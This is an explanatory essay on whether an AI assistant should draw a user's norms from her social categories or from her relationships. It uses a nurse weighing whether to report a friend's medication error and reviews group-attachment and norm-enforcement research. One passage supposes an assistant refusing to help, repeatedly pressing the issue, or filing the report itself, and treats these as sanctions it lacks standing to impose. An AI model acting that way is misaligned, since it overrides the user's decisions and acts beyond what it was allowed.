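# Whose norms should an AI assistant follow: those of a user's social categories or those of their relationships?

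## What it means for an assistant to adopt a user's norms

AI assistants are systems, built on language models, that advise people or act for them. Many of the questions people bring to them depend on what somebody else will expect, such as how blunt to be with a manager, how much to spend on a wedding present, or whether to mention a colleague's mistake. Social scientists call these shared expectations norms. People get most of their norms from groups, and they can belong to a group in two ways. An identity-based tie is attachment to the group as a whole, to its purpose or to what it stands for. A relationship-based tie is attachment to the group through bonds with particular members. Psychologists have found both in real groups, which they call common-identity and common-bond groups. Which kind of tie should an assistant use to work out a user's norms? Researchers do not appear to have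 tested assistants on that choice directly, so any conclusions about assistants have to be inferred from research on human groups.

Suppose hospital policy requires two nurses to verify the patient and the medication before anyone gives a dose. A nurse sees a friend on her ward give a drug without this check, and that evening she asks an assistant how she should respond. Her profession's rule is to report it, but people on her ward usually sort such things out privately, with nothing in writing. She thinks of herself as a nurse and takes some pride in it, but she also has to work next to this friend on Thursday.

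### What people do and what they approve of

In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Bicchieri (2014) describes one understanding of norms found across the social sciences, in which a norm concerns behaviour that a group collectively approves or disapproves of, and the group enforces the norm with sanctions. A sanction is any response that penalises breaking the norm, from silence to expulsion. One of her examples is a motorcycle club whose members all wear a red bandanna and take offence at anyone who doesn't. If only one member were left, that person could still wear the bandanna, but the norm would be gone because it consisted in what the members believed about one another.

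A descriptive norm is what people in a group do, or what members think they do. An injunctive norm is what they approve of. *Behavioral contagion on social media* uses organ donation as an example. Many people think it is noble, but far fewer sign up as donors.

Nursing also has large gaps between policy and practice. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fourteen studies, one of which observed nurses at an Australian children's hospital giving 3,563 doses that required a double-check. Policy called for the second nurse to check independently, but that happened for only 1.0% of the doses. For 92.5%, the nurses did a "primed" check, which is looser and more collaborative, and for the remaining 6.5% the check was incomplete or missing. The policy was therefore a very poor guide to what nurses on those wards did. Error reporting is also inconsistent.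 *Perceptions of Patient Safety Culture and Medication Error Reporting* found that the rate of appropriate reporting in South Korea was 29.6% among early-career nurses and 37.3% among mid-career nurses.

Counts like these don't settle what the injunctive norm is. Nurses might approve of independent checks but lack the time or the second nurse to do them, and Zhao and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to interruptions, workload and staffing. Or nurses might think the check is pointless. A minority in one of the studies doubted its value, and the evidence that double-checking reduces errors is thin.

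To find out what a group expects, one has to ask about beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes Bicchieri's account, in which a person prefers to follow a social norm on condition that she believes two things about the relevant group: that enough of its members conform in situations of this type (an empirical expectation), and that enough of them expect her to conform and may punish her if she does not (a normative expectation). How many is "enough" differs from person to person. *Determinants of hand hygiene compliance among nurses in US hospitals* applies this scheme to nurses and also measures what the nurse personally thinks she should do. These three beliefs could easily differ for the nurse with the careless friend, who might think reporting is right but have never seen a colleague do it and believe her colleagues would resent it if she did.

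Game theory gives one reason why a ward can drift so far from a rule that everybody knows. To apply Bicchieri's argument to double-checks, suppose that two nurses can each check the other's doses properly or skip the check. Without a norm, each nurse most prefers to skip while the other checks, followed by both checking, both skipping, and, worst of all, checking alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each nurse does better by skipping, so both skip and end up with their third-best outcome. On Bicchieri's account, a norm of cooperation reorders the outcomes. Both checking is now best and both skipping is second. Skipping while the other checks drops to third because it brings sanctions, and checking alone is still worst. Each nurse now does best by matching the other, so there are two stable outcomes, both checking and both skipping. A profession can therefore publish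 the norm to all its members without determining which outcome a given ward reaches.

An observer also cannot always infer the norm from what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's 1972 study of the Ik, whose starving hunters went out alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. They shared little, but a norm of sharing explains why they hunted alone. Similarly, a nurse who deliberately looks away while her friend prepares a dose may be avoiding a rule because she feels bound by it.

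### The operative norm

An assistant needs to know the operative norm, meaning the norm that the user accepts, or that others actually hold the user to, in the situation at hand. Two conflicting norms can be operative at once. The nurse, for example, may accept her profession's rule while her colleagues hold her to the ward's habit. An assistant must report both norms to describe her problem fully.

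An operative norm differs from both a personal preference and a private view of what is right. If the nurse simply hates confrontation, that is a preference, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone on the ward approves. Bicchieri points to many studies that fail to find a link between people's personal beliefs about what is right and their behaviour, whereas their beliefs about what the relevant group thinks do correlate with behaviour, even among people who are indifferent to the norm or oppose it.

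The state lays down laws explicitly, specifying whom they bind, under what conditions, and what happens to those who break them, whereas a social norm usually has no author or date of origin, and its penalties are informal. Both can govern the same relationship. Employment, for example, is based on contracts, but in Bicchieri's view reputation and the threat of gossip or blacklisting usually have more influence on how people behave at work.

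People easily mistake a group's official code for the norm its members actually follow, because the code is written down and carries the group's name. The American Nurses Association's code of ethics for nurses in the United States is less blunt than "report it". Under its provision *Protection of Patient Health and Safety by Acting on Practice Issues*, a nurse with a concern about practice raises it with the person involved, when time and conditions allow. If the practice threatens a patient's welfare, she goes to the responsible manager, and if nobody corrects the problem, she goes to outside bodies such as licensing boards. *Raising Concerns*, published by the regulator, the Nursing and Midwifery Council, gives British nurses similar instructions. They can normally speak to the colleague or the line manager first, but doing nothing is unacceptable, and a nurse who fails to report a concern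 may put her registration at risk. So the profession and the ward more or less agree that the first step is to talk to the friend, but they differ over whether anything further happens.

Whether a code is operative depends on whether people act on it. Where managers and regulators enforce the threat to a nurse's registration, the code is as operative as any habit. Elsewhere it may have little effect. *Navigating safety in practice* (Habtu, Obstfelder and colleagues, 2026) draws on 218 hours of fieldwork with home-care staff in three Norwegian municipalities, where institutional guidelines stressed the reporting of medication errors. One nurse told the fieldworker that she preferred to speak to the colleague involved rather than file an incident report, and that she thought some colleagues might take a report personally. Other staff hesitated because they feared judgement or punishment, or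 because they got no feedback on reports. In one unit, reports increased after the leadership began to encourage them, which suggests that managers can change an operative norm. This small qualitative study cannot show how common the reluctance to report is, but it does show that the ward in the example is plausible.

### Predicting, advising and enforcing

Saying that an assistant "adopts" a user's norm can mean that it predicts the user will follow the norm, advises or speaks in line with it, or holds the user to it. Much of the disagreement about what assistants should do with group norms may arise because people switch between these meanings.

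In the most modest sense, adopting a user's norms means using them to predict what the user will do. Given the ward's habit and the low reporting rates in studies of nurses, an assistant might predict that this nurse will speak to her friend privately and take the matter no further. Even if that prediction is right, the assistant still has to decide what to tell her.

The forecast does not settle what the assistant should advise. She is asking because she has not decided, so telling her what she was going to do anyway does not help her. The forecast could also be right for bad reasons. She might keep quiet out of fear, like some of the Norwegian staff, while wishing she worked somewhere that people could speak up. Bicchieri describes an ingrained tendency to conclude that what is usual must be right. An assistant that turns its best prediction straight into advice does this by design.

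A forecast of the nurse's behaviour also contains no information about the patient. If the missed check was on insulin and the patient may have had the wrong dose, the Nursing and Midwifery Council tells nurses to report at once, and a ward's habit of discretion does not change that. Bicchieri's distinction between social and moral norms helps here, because the fact that nobody else pays is a reasonable excuse for not paying dues, but other people's conduct does not excuse serious harm. If the patient was never in danger and the friend was having a bad day, a private conversation may satisfy both the code and the ward. Good advice will then match the prediction, though for different reasons.

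Prediction still has a place in advice, because the nurse will have to live with the result. The American Nurses Association concedes that reporting may carry substantial risk for the nurse, though it holds that nurses must address threats to patient safety despite the risk. An assistant that recommends a formal report without any idea of how the ward will react has given her incomplete advice. Her colleagues' likely reaction belongs in the advice as a consequence of reporting, and perhaps as a reason to talk to her union first.

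An assistant's advice can also reinforce the norm it describes. In Bicchieri's account, conformity depends on what people expect others to do. If that is right, and enough nurses ask an assistant and believe its reply that "most wards handle this privately", those replies would strengthen the expectation that keeps the habit going. No study in this report measures this effect.

An assistant needs some care in speaking in line with a norm, because it can tell a user about a norm without being subject to it. *Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) separates norms that apply between people, which a model should recognise, from norms that apply to the model's own dealings with the user. Some norms apply to both, such as not prying into a person's finances uninvited. Loyalty to a workmate seems to apply only between people. The nurse may owe her friend some discretion, but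 the assistant has never worked with him and can understand her obligation without sharing it.

The strongest way for an assistant to adopt a norm is to hold the user to it. The assistant might refuse to help the nurse write a message that keeps the incident off the record, or bring the matter up again each time she logs in. If it can act on her behalf, it might file the report itself. These are sanctions or close to it, and imposing them requires some standing that making a forecast does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Geoffrey Brennan and three co-authors think the function of norms is to make members of a group accountable to each other. An assistant is not a member of the ward or the profession, so on that view it is unclear why the nurse should answer to it. Mistakes also do more harm here than in forecasting, because an assistant that enforces the wrong norm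 makes the nurse live by someone else's.

### Why a model has to guess

Users mostly cannot tell assistants which norms apply to them. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) explains why norms are also hard to learn. There are a great many, and they cover almost everything people do. They differ from group to group, can change within a single interaction, and are seldom spelled out in full. Sanctions carry little information, because people often respond to a breach with silence or avoidance, and the person who broke the norm has to work out what the offence was. In the paper's own tests, models copied members' personal quirks along with the norm a group enforced.

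The nurse's question therefore leaves out most of the relevant norms, and the assistant has two kinds of clue to them. One is her social category, a class that a person can be placed in, such as a profession, an age group or a nationality. The other is whatever she mentions about the people she works with. Her category is likely to be easier to use, because nursing codes are public documents and a language model's training data probably includes them. The ward's habit is a local norm, particular to one small group and usually unwritten, so the model can learn of it only from her.

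A social category is also weaker evidence of a user's norms than an identity-based tie. A nurse's registration makes her a nurse whether or not she cares about nursing. The psychologist Henri Tajfel, whose definition the Stanford entry quotes, counts membership as part of a person's social identity only together with the value and emotional significance the person attaches to it. An assistant that knows her job title does not yet know whether she shares the profession's norms.

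The assistant should often ask the nurse about her ward's norms, but her answer will be her belief about the ward, and people misjudge their own groups. The Stanford entry reports a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed would have let a flat to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. Likewise, the nurse's colleagues may each be privately waiting for somebody to start filing reports.

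## Attachment to a group and attachment to its members

Two nurses can be equally attached to the same ward for different reasons. One believes in the work and would feel much the same about the ward if all her colleagues were replaced. The other stays for the people on her shift. In 1994 the psychologists Deborah Prentice, Dale Miller and Jenifer Lightdale tested whether real groups differ in a similar way. They distinguished common-identity groups, whose members are attached mainly to the group itself, from common-bond groups, whose members are attached mainly to one another.

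### Evidence for two kinds of tie

Prentice, Miller and Lightdale first studied university eating clubs, where students eat and socialise, and then a varied sample of campus groups. Some of the eating clubs select their members and others don't. In both studies, people in common-identity groups felt more attached to the group than to its members, while people in common-bond groups felt at least as attached to the members as to the group.

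Members of common-bond groups can therefore still be attached to the group itself, but that attachment seems to depend on the people in it. In the second study, members' feelings about the group were more closely related to their ratings of individual members in common-bond groups than in common-identity groups. If a colleague behaved badly, the nurse who stays for her friends might well come to dislike the whole ward, while the nurse who believes in the work might only come to dislike that colleague.

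Attachment to a group and attachment to its members could be opposite ends of a single continuum, or they could be separate dimensions. A single continuum can't represent a choir whose members love both the music and each other, or a mailing list whose members feel neither attachment, because more of one type means less of the other. The choice also affects what an assistant can infer about a user. On a single continuum, a nurse's close friendships on her ward would be a reason to think she cares less about nursing, but on separate dimensions they wouldn't be.

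The two ties also seem to give people a sense of belonging in different ways. Easterbrook and Vignoles (2013), in *What does it mean to belong?*, asked psychology students to list five social categories and five networks they belonged to, and to rate how much each gave them a sense of belonging. The students rated them again three months later, and 111 provided usable data. The categories were most often nationality, university and gender, and the networks were most often family, friends and flatmates. Students came to feel more belonging in categories where they had seen the members as alike and themselves as typical. Similarity made no reliable difference in networks. Close bonds predicted belonging in both, though more strongly in networks. So a student's sense of belonging to her nationality or university may depend partly on her close bonds with other members. The sample was narrow,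 since 98 of the 111 were women and all were at the start of a psychology degree.

A much larger survey raises the question of whether people can tell the two attachments apart. In *What Makes People Feel Close to Online Groups?*, Kraut, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked 10,567 members of 6,458 Facebook groups nine questions: three about satisfaction with the group, three about closeness to people in it, and three about identification with the group as a whole. A statistical model with three separate factors fitted the answers very well, but the factors correlated at .90 on average, so the researchers merged all nine questions into one score. With a correlation that high, someone's answers about the group closely predict their answers about its members.

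The survey's design may explain some of this. Each person answered about only one group, so anyone who felt warmly towards it, or who tends to give high ratings, would have scored high on everything. Easterbrook and Vignoles compared several groups within the same person, which removes the effect of that tendency. Kraut and colleagues also found that the factors associated with attachment varied somewhat by type of group. Members of larger groups were less attached if the group existed to get something done, but more attached if it existed to discuss a topic. Having close friends in the group mattered a little less in task groups. These differences were small, together adding little more than one percentage point to the variation the model explained.

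The two ties may feel much the same to the person who has them and differ mainly in what would end them. If so, an assistant would learn little by asking the nurse how attached she is to her ward, and more by asking whether she would stay if her friends left or follow them to another hospital.

### Related concepts

In *Social Identity and Close Relationships*, Brewer (2007) describes a model she developed with Wendi Gardner, in which a person has an individual self, a relational self and a collective self. The relational self consists of ties to particular, irreplaceable people. The collective self comes from sharing a group with people one may never meet, and it relies on symbols rather than acquaintance. Brewer cites estimates that people can maintain about 15 close ties and a wider network of around 150. Personal acquaintance therefore can't hold together a group as large as a profession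 or a nation.

Brewer argues that neither form of belonging can replace the other. Her evidence includes studies by Eliot Smith and colleagues, who adapted a questionnaire about romantic attachment to ask about groups. Anxiety about groups correlated at .46 with anxiety about close relationships, and the two kinds of avoidance correlated at .33. These correlations are moderate and well below the .90 from Facebook. Someone can feel secure in her profession and still worry constantly about whether her friends like her.

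Brewer's distinction between relational and collective selves is about how people define themselves, and the same group can be part of both. A group can also matter to two members for different reasons. In one set of studies Brewer reports, women's ratings of how important their groups were depended more on attachment to the other members, and men's depended more on attachment to the group's identity. An assistant should be cautious about using this finding, because the differences are averages, mostly from Western societies, and in almost all the studies both sexes put relationships ahead of collective memberships. Guessing a user's kind of attachment from their gender would also be another inference from a social category.

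Sociologists have an older term, the primary group, for a small face-to-face group such as a family or a circle of close friends. The term describes the group, whereas a relationship-based tie is one person's attachment. A teenager can therefore belong to a primary group, their family, without feeling close to anyone in it.

The nearest equivalent in recent psychology is the intimacy group. Milanov, Rubin and Paolini, in *Types of Ingroup Identification as a Function of Group Type*, compared intimacy groups with social categories and with task groups, such as work colleagues or business partners. They asked each of 81 people about one group. Identification through closeness and care was strongest in intimacy groups, and the feeling of being a typical, interchangeable member was strongest in social categories. Task groups scored highest on identification based on expecting a fair return for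 one's effort, but their lead over social categories was not statistically significant.

That result matters for the nurse because a ward is primarily a task group. Her colleagues may cover for her mistakes because they expect her to cover for theirs. This arrangement doesn't require friendship or pride in the profession, so an assistant that looked only for the two ties could miss it.

Entitativity is the degree to which a collection of people seems to be a single unit. Easterbrook and Vignoles cite an experiment in which people judged the unity of a hive of bees. Participants based their judgement on how similar the bees were when researchers described the hive as a category, and on the bees' interaction when researchers described it as interacting members. A group can therefore seem like a unit for either reason. If the nurse says "the ward won't like it", she thinks of the ward as a unit,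 but we can't tell from this which tie she has to it.

In identity fusion, a person feels at one with a group without losing the sense of being an individual, and regards its other members as something like family. Both ties are strong at once, which can be represented on two dimensions but not on a single continuum. Fusion can happen in a family or a work team. It can also extend to a whole nation, when people project their feelings for members they know onto members they have never met.

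Fusion also seems to differ from strong identification in how people respond to their group's failures. After the 2008 elections in Spain and the United States, people who were fused with their party internalised both victory and defeat, while people who identified strongly with it but weren't fused internalised only victory. In another study, students who were strongly fused with their university were willing to report a fellow student for cheating, even when doing so would disadvantage them somewhat. The cheat wasn't necessarily a friend, so the study doesn't show what the nurse would do, but it is a reason not to assume that someone devoted to a group and its members will keep quiet about what those members do.

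### Hard cases

Suppose a woman keeps the books for her family's building firm. She may work there for her father and brother, out of pride in a firm that carries the family's name, or just for the wage. One test is to imagine that the family sells the firm and the new owners offer to keep her on. If she would leave with her brother, her tie was mainly to him. Her cousin, who also works there, might happily stay. The definitions don't settle whether the firm is a common-identity or a common-bond group, but an assistant advising one person only needs to know that person's tie. Easterbrook and Vignoles likewise don't assume that a group is always one type.

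The difference can affect the advice. If the bookkeeper notices that her brother is putting private expenses through the accounts, a tie to the firm may conflict with a tie to him. If she has both, an assistant that has detected only one will treat her problem as simpler than it is.

Members of the same congregation can be attached to the religion or to one another. One member moves to another city and joins a church of the same denomination within a month. Another lost his faith long ago but still comes every Sunday because his friends do. If he moved away, he would lose nearly everything he values about the congregation. Both would probably give the same answer if asked their religion, but only the first is attached to the religion itself.

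Attachment to a group can grow into attachment to its members. People join a fan forum to talk about a television series, and after a few years some of them are going to each other's weddings. Researchers have seen this happen in an online chess group, whose members became friends through playing and talking together. The attachment to the group can fade as the friendships grow, though it doesn't have to. A member who no longer watches the series may still log in every evening to talk to her friends. An assistant told only which forum she uses might explain fandom etiquette when she wants to know how to apologise to a friend.

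An age band is a simpler case, a social category with neither kind of tie. Hardly anybody feels attached to being between 35 and 44, and most people in that band have never met each other. Some people do identify with a generation, which gives them an identity-based tie, but a date of birth doesn't show which people do.

### From a category to a tie

The same is true of most entries in a demographic profile, meaning a list of a user's social categories. A profile that describes someone as a nurse, 38, Spanish and Catholic lists four categories but none of her ties to other people. She may care deeply about one of these categories and hardly at all about the rest.

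People don't always think about their social categories, even when asked to. In the study by Milanov and colleagues, 48 of the 129 people who completed the questionnaire said they would answer about a different type of group from the one in their instructions. Some had instructions to consider a category such as gender or religion but chose their work colleagues or a sports team instead. They may have misread the instructions, or the category may not have meant enough to them to be worth thinking about.

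A category can still be useful evidence, because other people may hold the user to its norms whether or not she accepts them. A regulator applies its code even to nurses who don't identify with the profession, and relatives may expect a widow of seventy to behave as they think widows should. An assistant can reasonably use a category to guess what others will expect of a user, but the category is much weaker evidence of what she expects of herself.

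One large experiment shows how little a category can mean to its members and how they can become attached to it. *Building Member Attachment in Online Communities*, by Ren, Harper and colleagues, describes a six-month experiment in 2007 with 4,818 users of MovieLens. The website recommends films based on users' ratings, and the researchers ran different versions of it. An algorithm sorted the users by taste into ten groups named after animals. About a third of the users, the control group, kept the old site and did not see the groups.

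Another third saw features meant to build an identity-based tie. These included the name and icon of the user's group, a page about the films it liked, news of its recent activity, and a ranking against the other groups. One group's description was "Bears love to watch sci-fi and fantasy blockbusters while not hibernating." The remaining third saw features meant to build relationship-based ties. These included other users' profiles and pictures, lists of films that two users both liked, a way to leave each other messages, and repeated news of what the same few people were doing. In both thirds, the combination of features varied by user.

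At the end, Ren and colleagues asked users how attached they felt to their movie group, on a scale from one to five. The control group averaged 1.69, so these users felt little attachment even though an algorithm had matched them with people who shared their tastes. Users who had seen the group features averaged 2.97, and those who had seen the features about individuals averaged 2.15. So six months of names, icons and rankings brought people roughly to the middle of the scale. Even these averages may be too high for the typical user, since only 280 people answered the survey and they had visited the site more often than those who didn't.

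The group features also led people to visit the site more often, an average of 7.15 times, compared with 4.96 in the control group and 5.52 among users with the individual features. Neither set of features made people stay with the site for longer. The individual features did not reliably increase attachment to other users. Only 20 of the 1,649 people assigned to those features left a message, although not all of them had a version of the site with messaging.

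This doesn't show that relationship-based ties are weaker. In a follow-up laboratory experiment lasting an hour, 56 people had to use the features they were assigned, and the two sets worked about equally well. That experiment also had a weakness, because participants had to imagine how they would feel after six months on the site. Together, the experiments suggest that a website can give people a group to belong to much more easily than it can give them friends. Friendship needs repeated contact and some willingness to talk about oneself, and most people had come to MovieLens to find a film. Among established users, the individual features reduced visits to 4.2, compared with 4.8 in the control group.

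The two attachments were more distinct here than on Facebook. They correlated at .42 among users with the group features and .69 among users with the individual ones. Ren and colleagues suggest that people are often attached to a group without being close to anyone in it, but that the reverse is less common, perhaps because people who make friends in a group come to like the group as well. If that holds more widely, an assistant that hears about a user's close friends in a group can expect her to feel some attachment to the group too, but it can infer much less about whether she has friends there from hearing that she is proud of the group.

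If repeated reminders of a group can strengthen people's attachment to it, as they may have in the MovieLens study, an assistant that keeps beginning its advice with "as a nurse" might strengthen a user's attachment to nursing. Its guess that the user identifies with nursing would then become more accurate partly because the assistant kept repeating it. Nobody seems to have tested this, and a few words of advice are a much weaker treatment than MovieLens's six months of icons and rankings. But people may consult an assistant every day, whereas the average MovieLens user visited about once a month.

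Relationship-based ties may also end sooner than category-based ones. When Easterbrook and Vignoles surveyed their students again after three months, the students had left 16% of the networks they had listed and 6% of the categories. First- and second-year students probably change flatmates and friends more often than most people. Still, an assistant's information about a user's relationships is likely to go out of date before its information about her nationality or profession. If the nurse's friend takes a job at another hospital, an assistant relying on an old conversation may keep advising her as though she still had to work with him.

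## How each kind of group keeps members to its norms

Two nurses might both check a colleague's doses properly, one because she thinks a good nurse would, and the other because her friends on the shift would think less of her if she didn't. The first would do it even on a ward full of strangers. The two might act quite differently from each other if they moved to another ward or if nobody could tell who had skipped a check.

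### Following the typical member

Self-categorization theory, a psychological account of how groups influence people, describes how a nurse who believes in nursing comes to follow its norms. She thinks of herself as one nurse among many. She has a picture of what nurses have in common and what sets them apart from other people, and she uses it to guide her own conduct. Nobody has to reward or punish her, and she needn't know any other nurses personally. In *Refining the cognitive redefinition of the group*, Postmes and Spears argue that a common-identity group influences its members this way, through a shared property such as an attitude or a goal.

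The typical member people picture isn't necessarily the average member, because they form that picture partly by comparing their group with others. Nurses in a dispute with hospital managers may come to see speaking up for patients as what nurses do, and the nurse they have in mind may be more outspoken than most nurses are. Self-categorization theorists use this to explain group polarization, the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further that way after discussing it. According to Postmes and Spears, though, the supporting evidence comes mainly from studies that drew attention to a rival group. Researchers who tested the theory in ordinary small-group discussions, with no rival group in view, did not find reliable polarization, although most studies that do find it used very similar small groups. The process may therefore affect a nurse more during a dispute with management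 than on a quiet night shift.

If members of common-identity groups all follow the same picture, they should behave more alike than members of common-bond groups. Kai Sassenberg tested this on internet chat channels in the second study of *Common Bond and Common Identity Groups on the Internet* (2002). He treated on-topic channels, where people came to discuss a particular subject, as common-identity groups, and off-topic channels, where people came mainly to talk to each other, as common-bond groups. He then looked at how much users' greetings and smileys varied in each channel.

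His measure of variety, or heterogeneity, is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each form of expression. Suppose 8 of 10 greetings in one channel are "hi" and 2 are "hello". Heterogeneity is then 1 − (.8² + .2²) = .32. If 4 are "hi", 3 are "hello" and 3 are "hey" in another channel, it is 1 − (.4² + .3² + .3²) = .66. If everybody used the same greeting, it would be zero. Heterogeneity is also the chance that two greetings picked at random, with the first put back before the second draw, will differ.

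By this measure, users of on-topic channels were more uniform than users of off-topic ones, as predicted. Sassenberg also found that the on-topic users' stronger identification with their channel statistically accounted for the difference.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. People chose their own channels, so uniformity could have made users identify with a channel as easily as identification could have made them uniform. Also, a nurse who reports a friend takes a much larger risk than someone who types the same smiley as everyone else, so it isn't clear that a habit of matching other people's greetings helps predict whether she will report.

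### Keeping the regard of people one knows

The nurse who stays for her friends does what she thinks they would approve of, because she values their company and help and wants to stay on good terms with them. They respond with warmth or favours if she conforms, and with coolness if she doesn't. The sociologist Christine Horne adds, in a chapter of Xenitidou and Edmonds's *The Complexity of Social Norms*, that following a group's norms is also a way to show others that one is reliable and worth dealing with.

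If a member's friends can't tell who did what, they can't think better or worse of her for it, so anonymity should weaken a common-bond group's influence. Postmes and Spears predicted that anonymity would strengthen a common-identity group's influence, because members who can't see one another as individuals are less distracted from what they share.

To test both predictions, the researchers put students who didn't know each other into groups of three and had them talk through a chat program. Thirty groups completed the experiment. The researchers explained the two kinds of group to the students and then pretended to match them, but actually assigned them at random. Students in the common-bond condition described themselves and their two best friends by choosing from 40 adjectives, and then read that the others in their group could well have been their close friends. Students in the common-identity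 condition answered 43 questions about their values and politics, and then read that the others in their group shared their outlook. In half the groups, the students saw photographs of each other on the screen during the discussion.

Each group spent 15 minutes discussing the spread of temporary work contracts and 15 discussing a plan to build an airport on an artificial island. A pilot study had shown that students generally opposed both and assumed other students did too, so opposition was already a student norm. Postmes and Spears measured influence by how closely participants' views matched that norm after each discussion.

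Anonymity reduced the influence of the norm in common-bond groups and seemed to increase it in common-identity groups, though Postmes and Spears call the increase only a trend. This difference between the two kinds of group was statistically reliable on both topics, but the evidence is stronger for the reduction than for the increase. Neither kind of group had more influence overall.

The students' impressions of each other followed a similar pattern. Members of common-bond groups rated their ability to form an impression of the others higher with photographs (5.70 on a nine-point scale) than without (4.77), while members of common-identity groups rated it lower with photographs (4.89) than without (5.91). Perhaps seeing the others as "someone like me" was enough for members of common-identity groups to form an impression, and photographs complicated it. Groups whose members felt they had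 a clear impression of each other after the first discussion were also closer to the norm after the second. Postmes and Spears looked for this link after seeing their results, so it needs testing in a new study.

An obvious weakness of the experiment is that the researchers told students what kind of group they were in, so some may have acted as they thought such a group should. Postmes and Spears seem right to reply that this can't easily explain the result, because students would also have had to guess that anonymity was supposed to work differently in the two kinds of group. It matters more for the nurse that members of the common-bond groups had no real bond. They were strangers who believed they might have been friends, and they risked nothing by disagreeing about an airport, whereas real friends have a history and would lose something in a falling-out.

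### Whether close ties strengthen enforcement

The sociologist George Homans thought closer groups were better at enforcing their norms because their members have more to lose. He described social control as an exchange in which people comply with the group's norms and their peers give them approval in return. But somebody has to withhold approval from people who don't comply, and that can be unpleasant. If a nurse confronts a colleague about skipped checks, the whole ward may benefit, but only she has to face the colleague at handover, so each nurse would prefer somebody else to do it. Social scientists call this a second-order free-rider problem because people are tempted to leave the enforcing to others, just as they are tempted to leave the work to others.

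Horne argues that close ties give people a reason to enforce norms. People who depend on one another want to stay on good terms with whoever enforces a norm, so they support that person. The enforcer expects this support, and it makes up for some of the unpleasantness of enforcing. Horne uses the term "metanorms" for norms about whether and how to punish. Washington State University's *Confronting bad behavior* illustrates her theory with a playground, where an adult is more likely to object to someone's behaviour when she is with like-minded friends than when she is alone.

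Horne tested the idea in four experiments in which a computer-simulated thief stole points from members of a group. The victim could pay to punish the thief, and the other members could then give the victim more or fewer points. When Horne made members more dependent on what they received from each other, they gave larger rewards to victims who had punished the thief, and victims punished more often in groups with larger rewards. Some groups rewarded punishment that cost them more in total than it saved. In one of these experiments, Horne and Cutlip (2002) found that when punishing was expensive, people punished less but gave more approval to those who did. In *Explaining Norm Enforcement*, Horne concluded that people supported punishers out of concern for their relationships, not because of the costs and benefits of the punishment.

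Expected support may matter as much as actual support. Horne showed students photographs of a "good" or a "bad" neighbourhood and asked them to imagine seeing a crime there. Those who saw the bad neighbourhood said they would be less likely to step in, and their expectations of how residents would react accounted for the whole difference. The crimes were imagined, but the finding suggests how everyone on a ward could disapprove of skipped checks and still say nothing, if each nurse expects that nobody will back her up.

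Andreas Flache and Michael Macy came to a different conclusion in 1996. In their abstract, reproduced in the University of Groningen's *Article by Andreas Flache and Michael Macy among ten most cited articles* (2011), they point out that earlier versions of Homans's theory left out a simpler exchange, in which two people trade approval for approval regardless of what either does for the group. In their simulations, people learned this exchange more easily than the exchange of approval for work, so the group's social pressure went into maintaining friendships and the common task suffered.

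*How May Virtual Communication Shape Cooperation in a Work Team?* (Flache, 2004) describes in detail a later version of the model that shows where this happens. In one simulation, ten people form a team. In each round, each person decides whether to work and, separately, whether to show approval to each of the others. Working takes 0.15 from a person's payoff and adds 1 to a pot that all ten share equally, so the worker gets back only 0.1. If everyone works, each ends up with 0.85. Anyone who shirks while the other nine work gets 0.9, and if everyone shirks, they all get nothing.

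The simulated workers learn by trial and error. They start with an even chance of working and an even chance of approving of each colleague. After every round they compare what they got with the midpoint of what they could have got. If they got more than the midpoint, they become more likely to repeat what they did, and if they got less, they become less likely to.

Suppose a worker shows approval to a colleague. She judges whether this was worthwhile by what the colleague does in the same round. She counts 0.1 if the colleague works and *f*, the value she places on friendship for its own sake, if the colleague approves of her in return. The most she can get is 0.1 + *f*, so the midpoint is half of that. If the colleague shirks but returns her approval, she gets only *f*, which is above the midpoint only when *f* is greater than 0.1.

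If *f* is 0.05, the shirking friend gives her 0.05, which is below the midpoint of 0.075. She is dissatisfied, her approval becomes unreliable, and the friend eventually learns that shirking isn't worthwhile. If *f* is 0.2, the friend gives her 0.2, which is above the midpoint of 0.15, so she is satisfied and keeps approving of the friend, who does no work. The friend has no reason to change either, because approval also affects how people feel about their own decision to work or shirk. Approval from nine colleagues is worth 1.8 to each of them, well above the midpoint of 1.325 for that decision. A team where everyone likes each other and nobody works is therefore stable.

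After 1,000 rounds, the average chance that a team member would work was almost 100% when *f* was 0.05, about 58% when it was 0.1, and 40% when it was 0.2. Flache also simulated teams that worked entirely online, assuming approval was worth a quarter as much to their members. The chance of working was then about 70% at all three values of *f*. Weaker ties made members less likely to work in teams that wanted little friendship and more likely to work in teams that wanted a lot.

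These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and aren't estimates for any real team. When Flache tested the idea in an earlier laboratory experiment, exchanges between pairs harmed the common task mainly when participants had little interest in how well the team did.

Horne partly disagrees with Flache and Macy because they have different offenders in mind. Horne's thief was a computer program that no one had ties to, so a victim could punish it and gain everyone's goodwill. In Flache and Macy's model, the offender is also a source of approval, and punishing a colleague means losing that approval. Horne accepts that strong ties between an offender and a would-be punisher tend to reduce punishment. Nurses on a ward who are close friends might therefore punish an agency nurse harshly for skipping a check but say nothing when one of their friends skips it.

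That can't be the whole explanation, though, because Horne also ran two experiments in which the offenders were members of the group. Four people could contribute to a common fund and then give each other points, and they could punish anyone who hadn't contributed by giving them fewer. In some groups, points from others were worth three times as much as a member's own, so members depended heavily on one another, including on the people they might punish. They still punished, and did so most when they were highly dependent and each contribution was also worth a lot to the group. More valuable contributions alone made no difference.

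Together with Flache's laboratory result, this suggests that depending on each other makes members stricter about a common task when they care about it, but that friendship gives them a reason to let it go when they don't. The two researchers used different games, and no single study has tested this inference. If it is right, the nurse's friends may shrug off a missed check on a routine dose, particularly if they doubt that double-checking helps, but react quite differently when a patient has come to harm.

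Formal enforcement may also change this. In another of Horne's experiments, groups could pay taxes for a "legal system" that made punishing offenders cheaper. Where the system was strong, members used it, gave less support to people who punished offenders, and came to value their relationships less. If hospitals work the same way, a good incident-reporting system might make nurses less willing to support a colleague who speaks to somebody directly about an error. That wouldn't necessarily be a loss, since the reports might catch more errors than the conversations did.

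### How uniform and how readable the norms are

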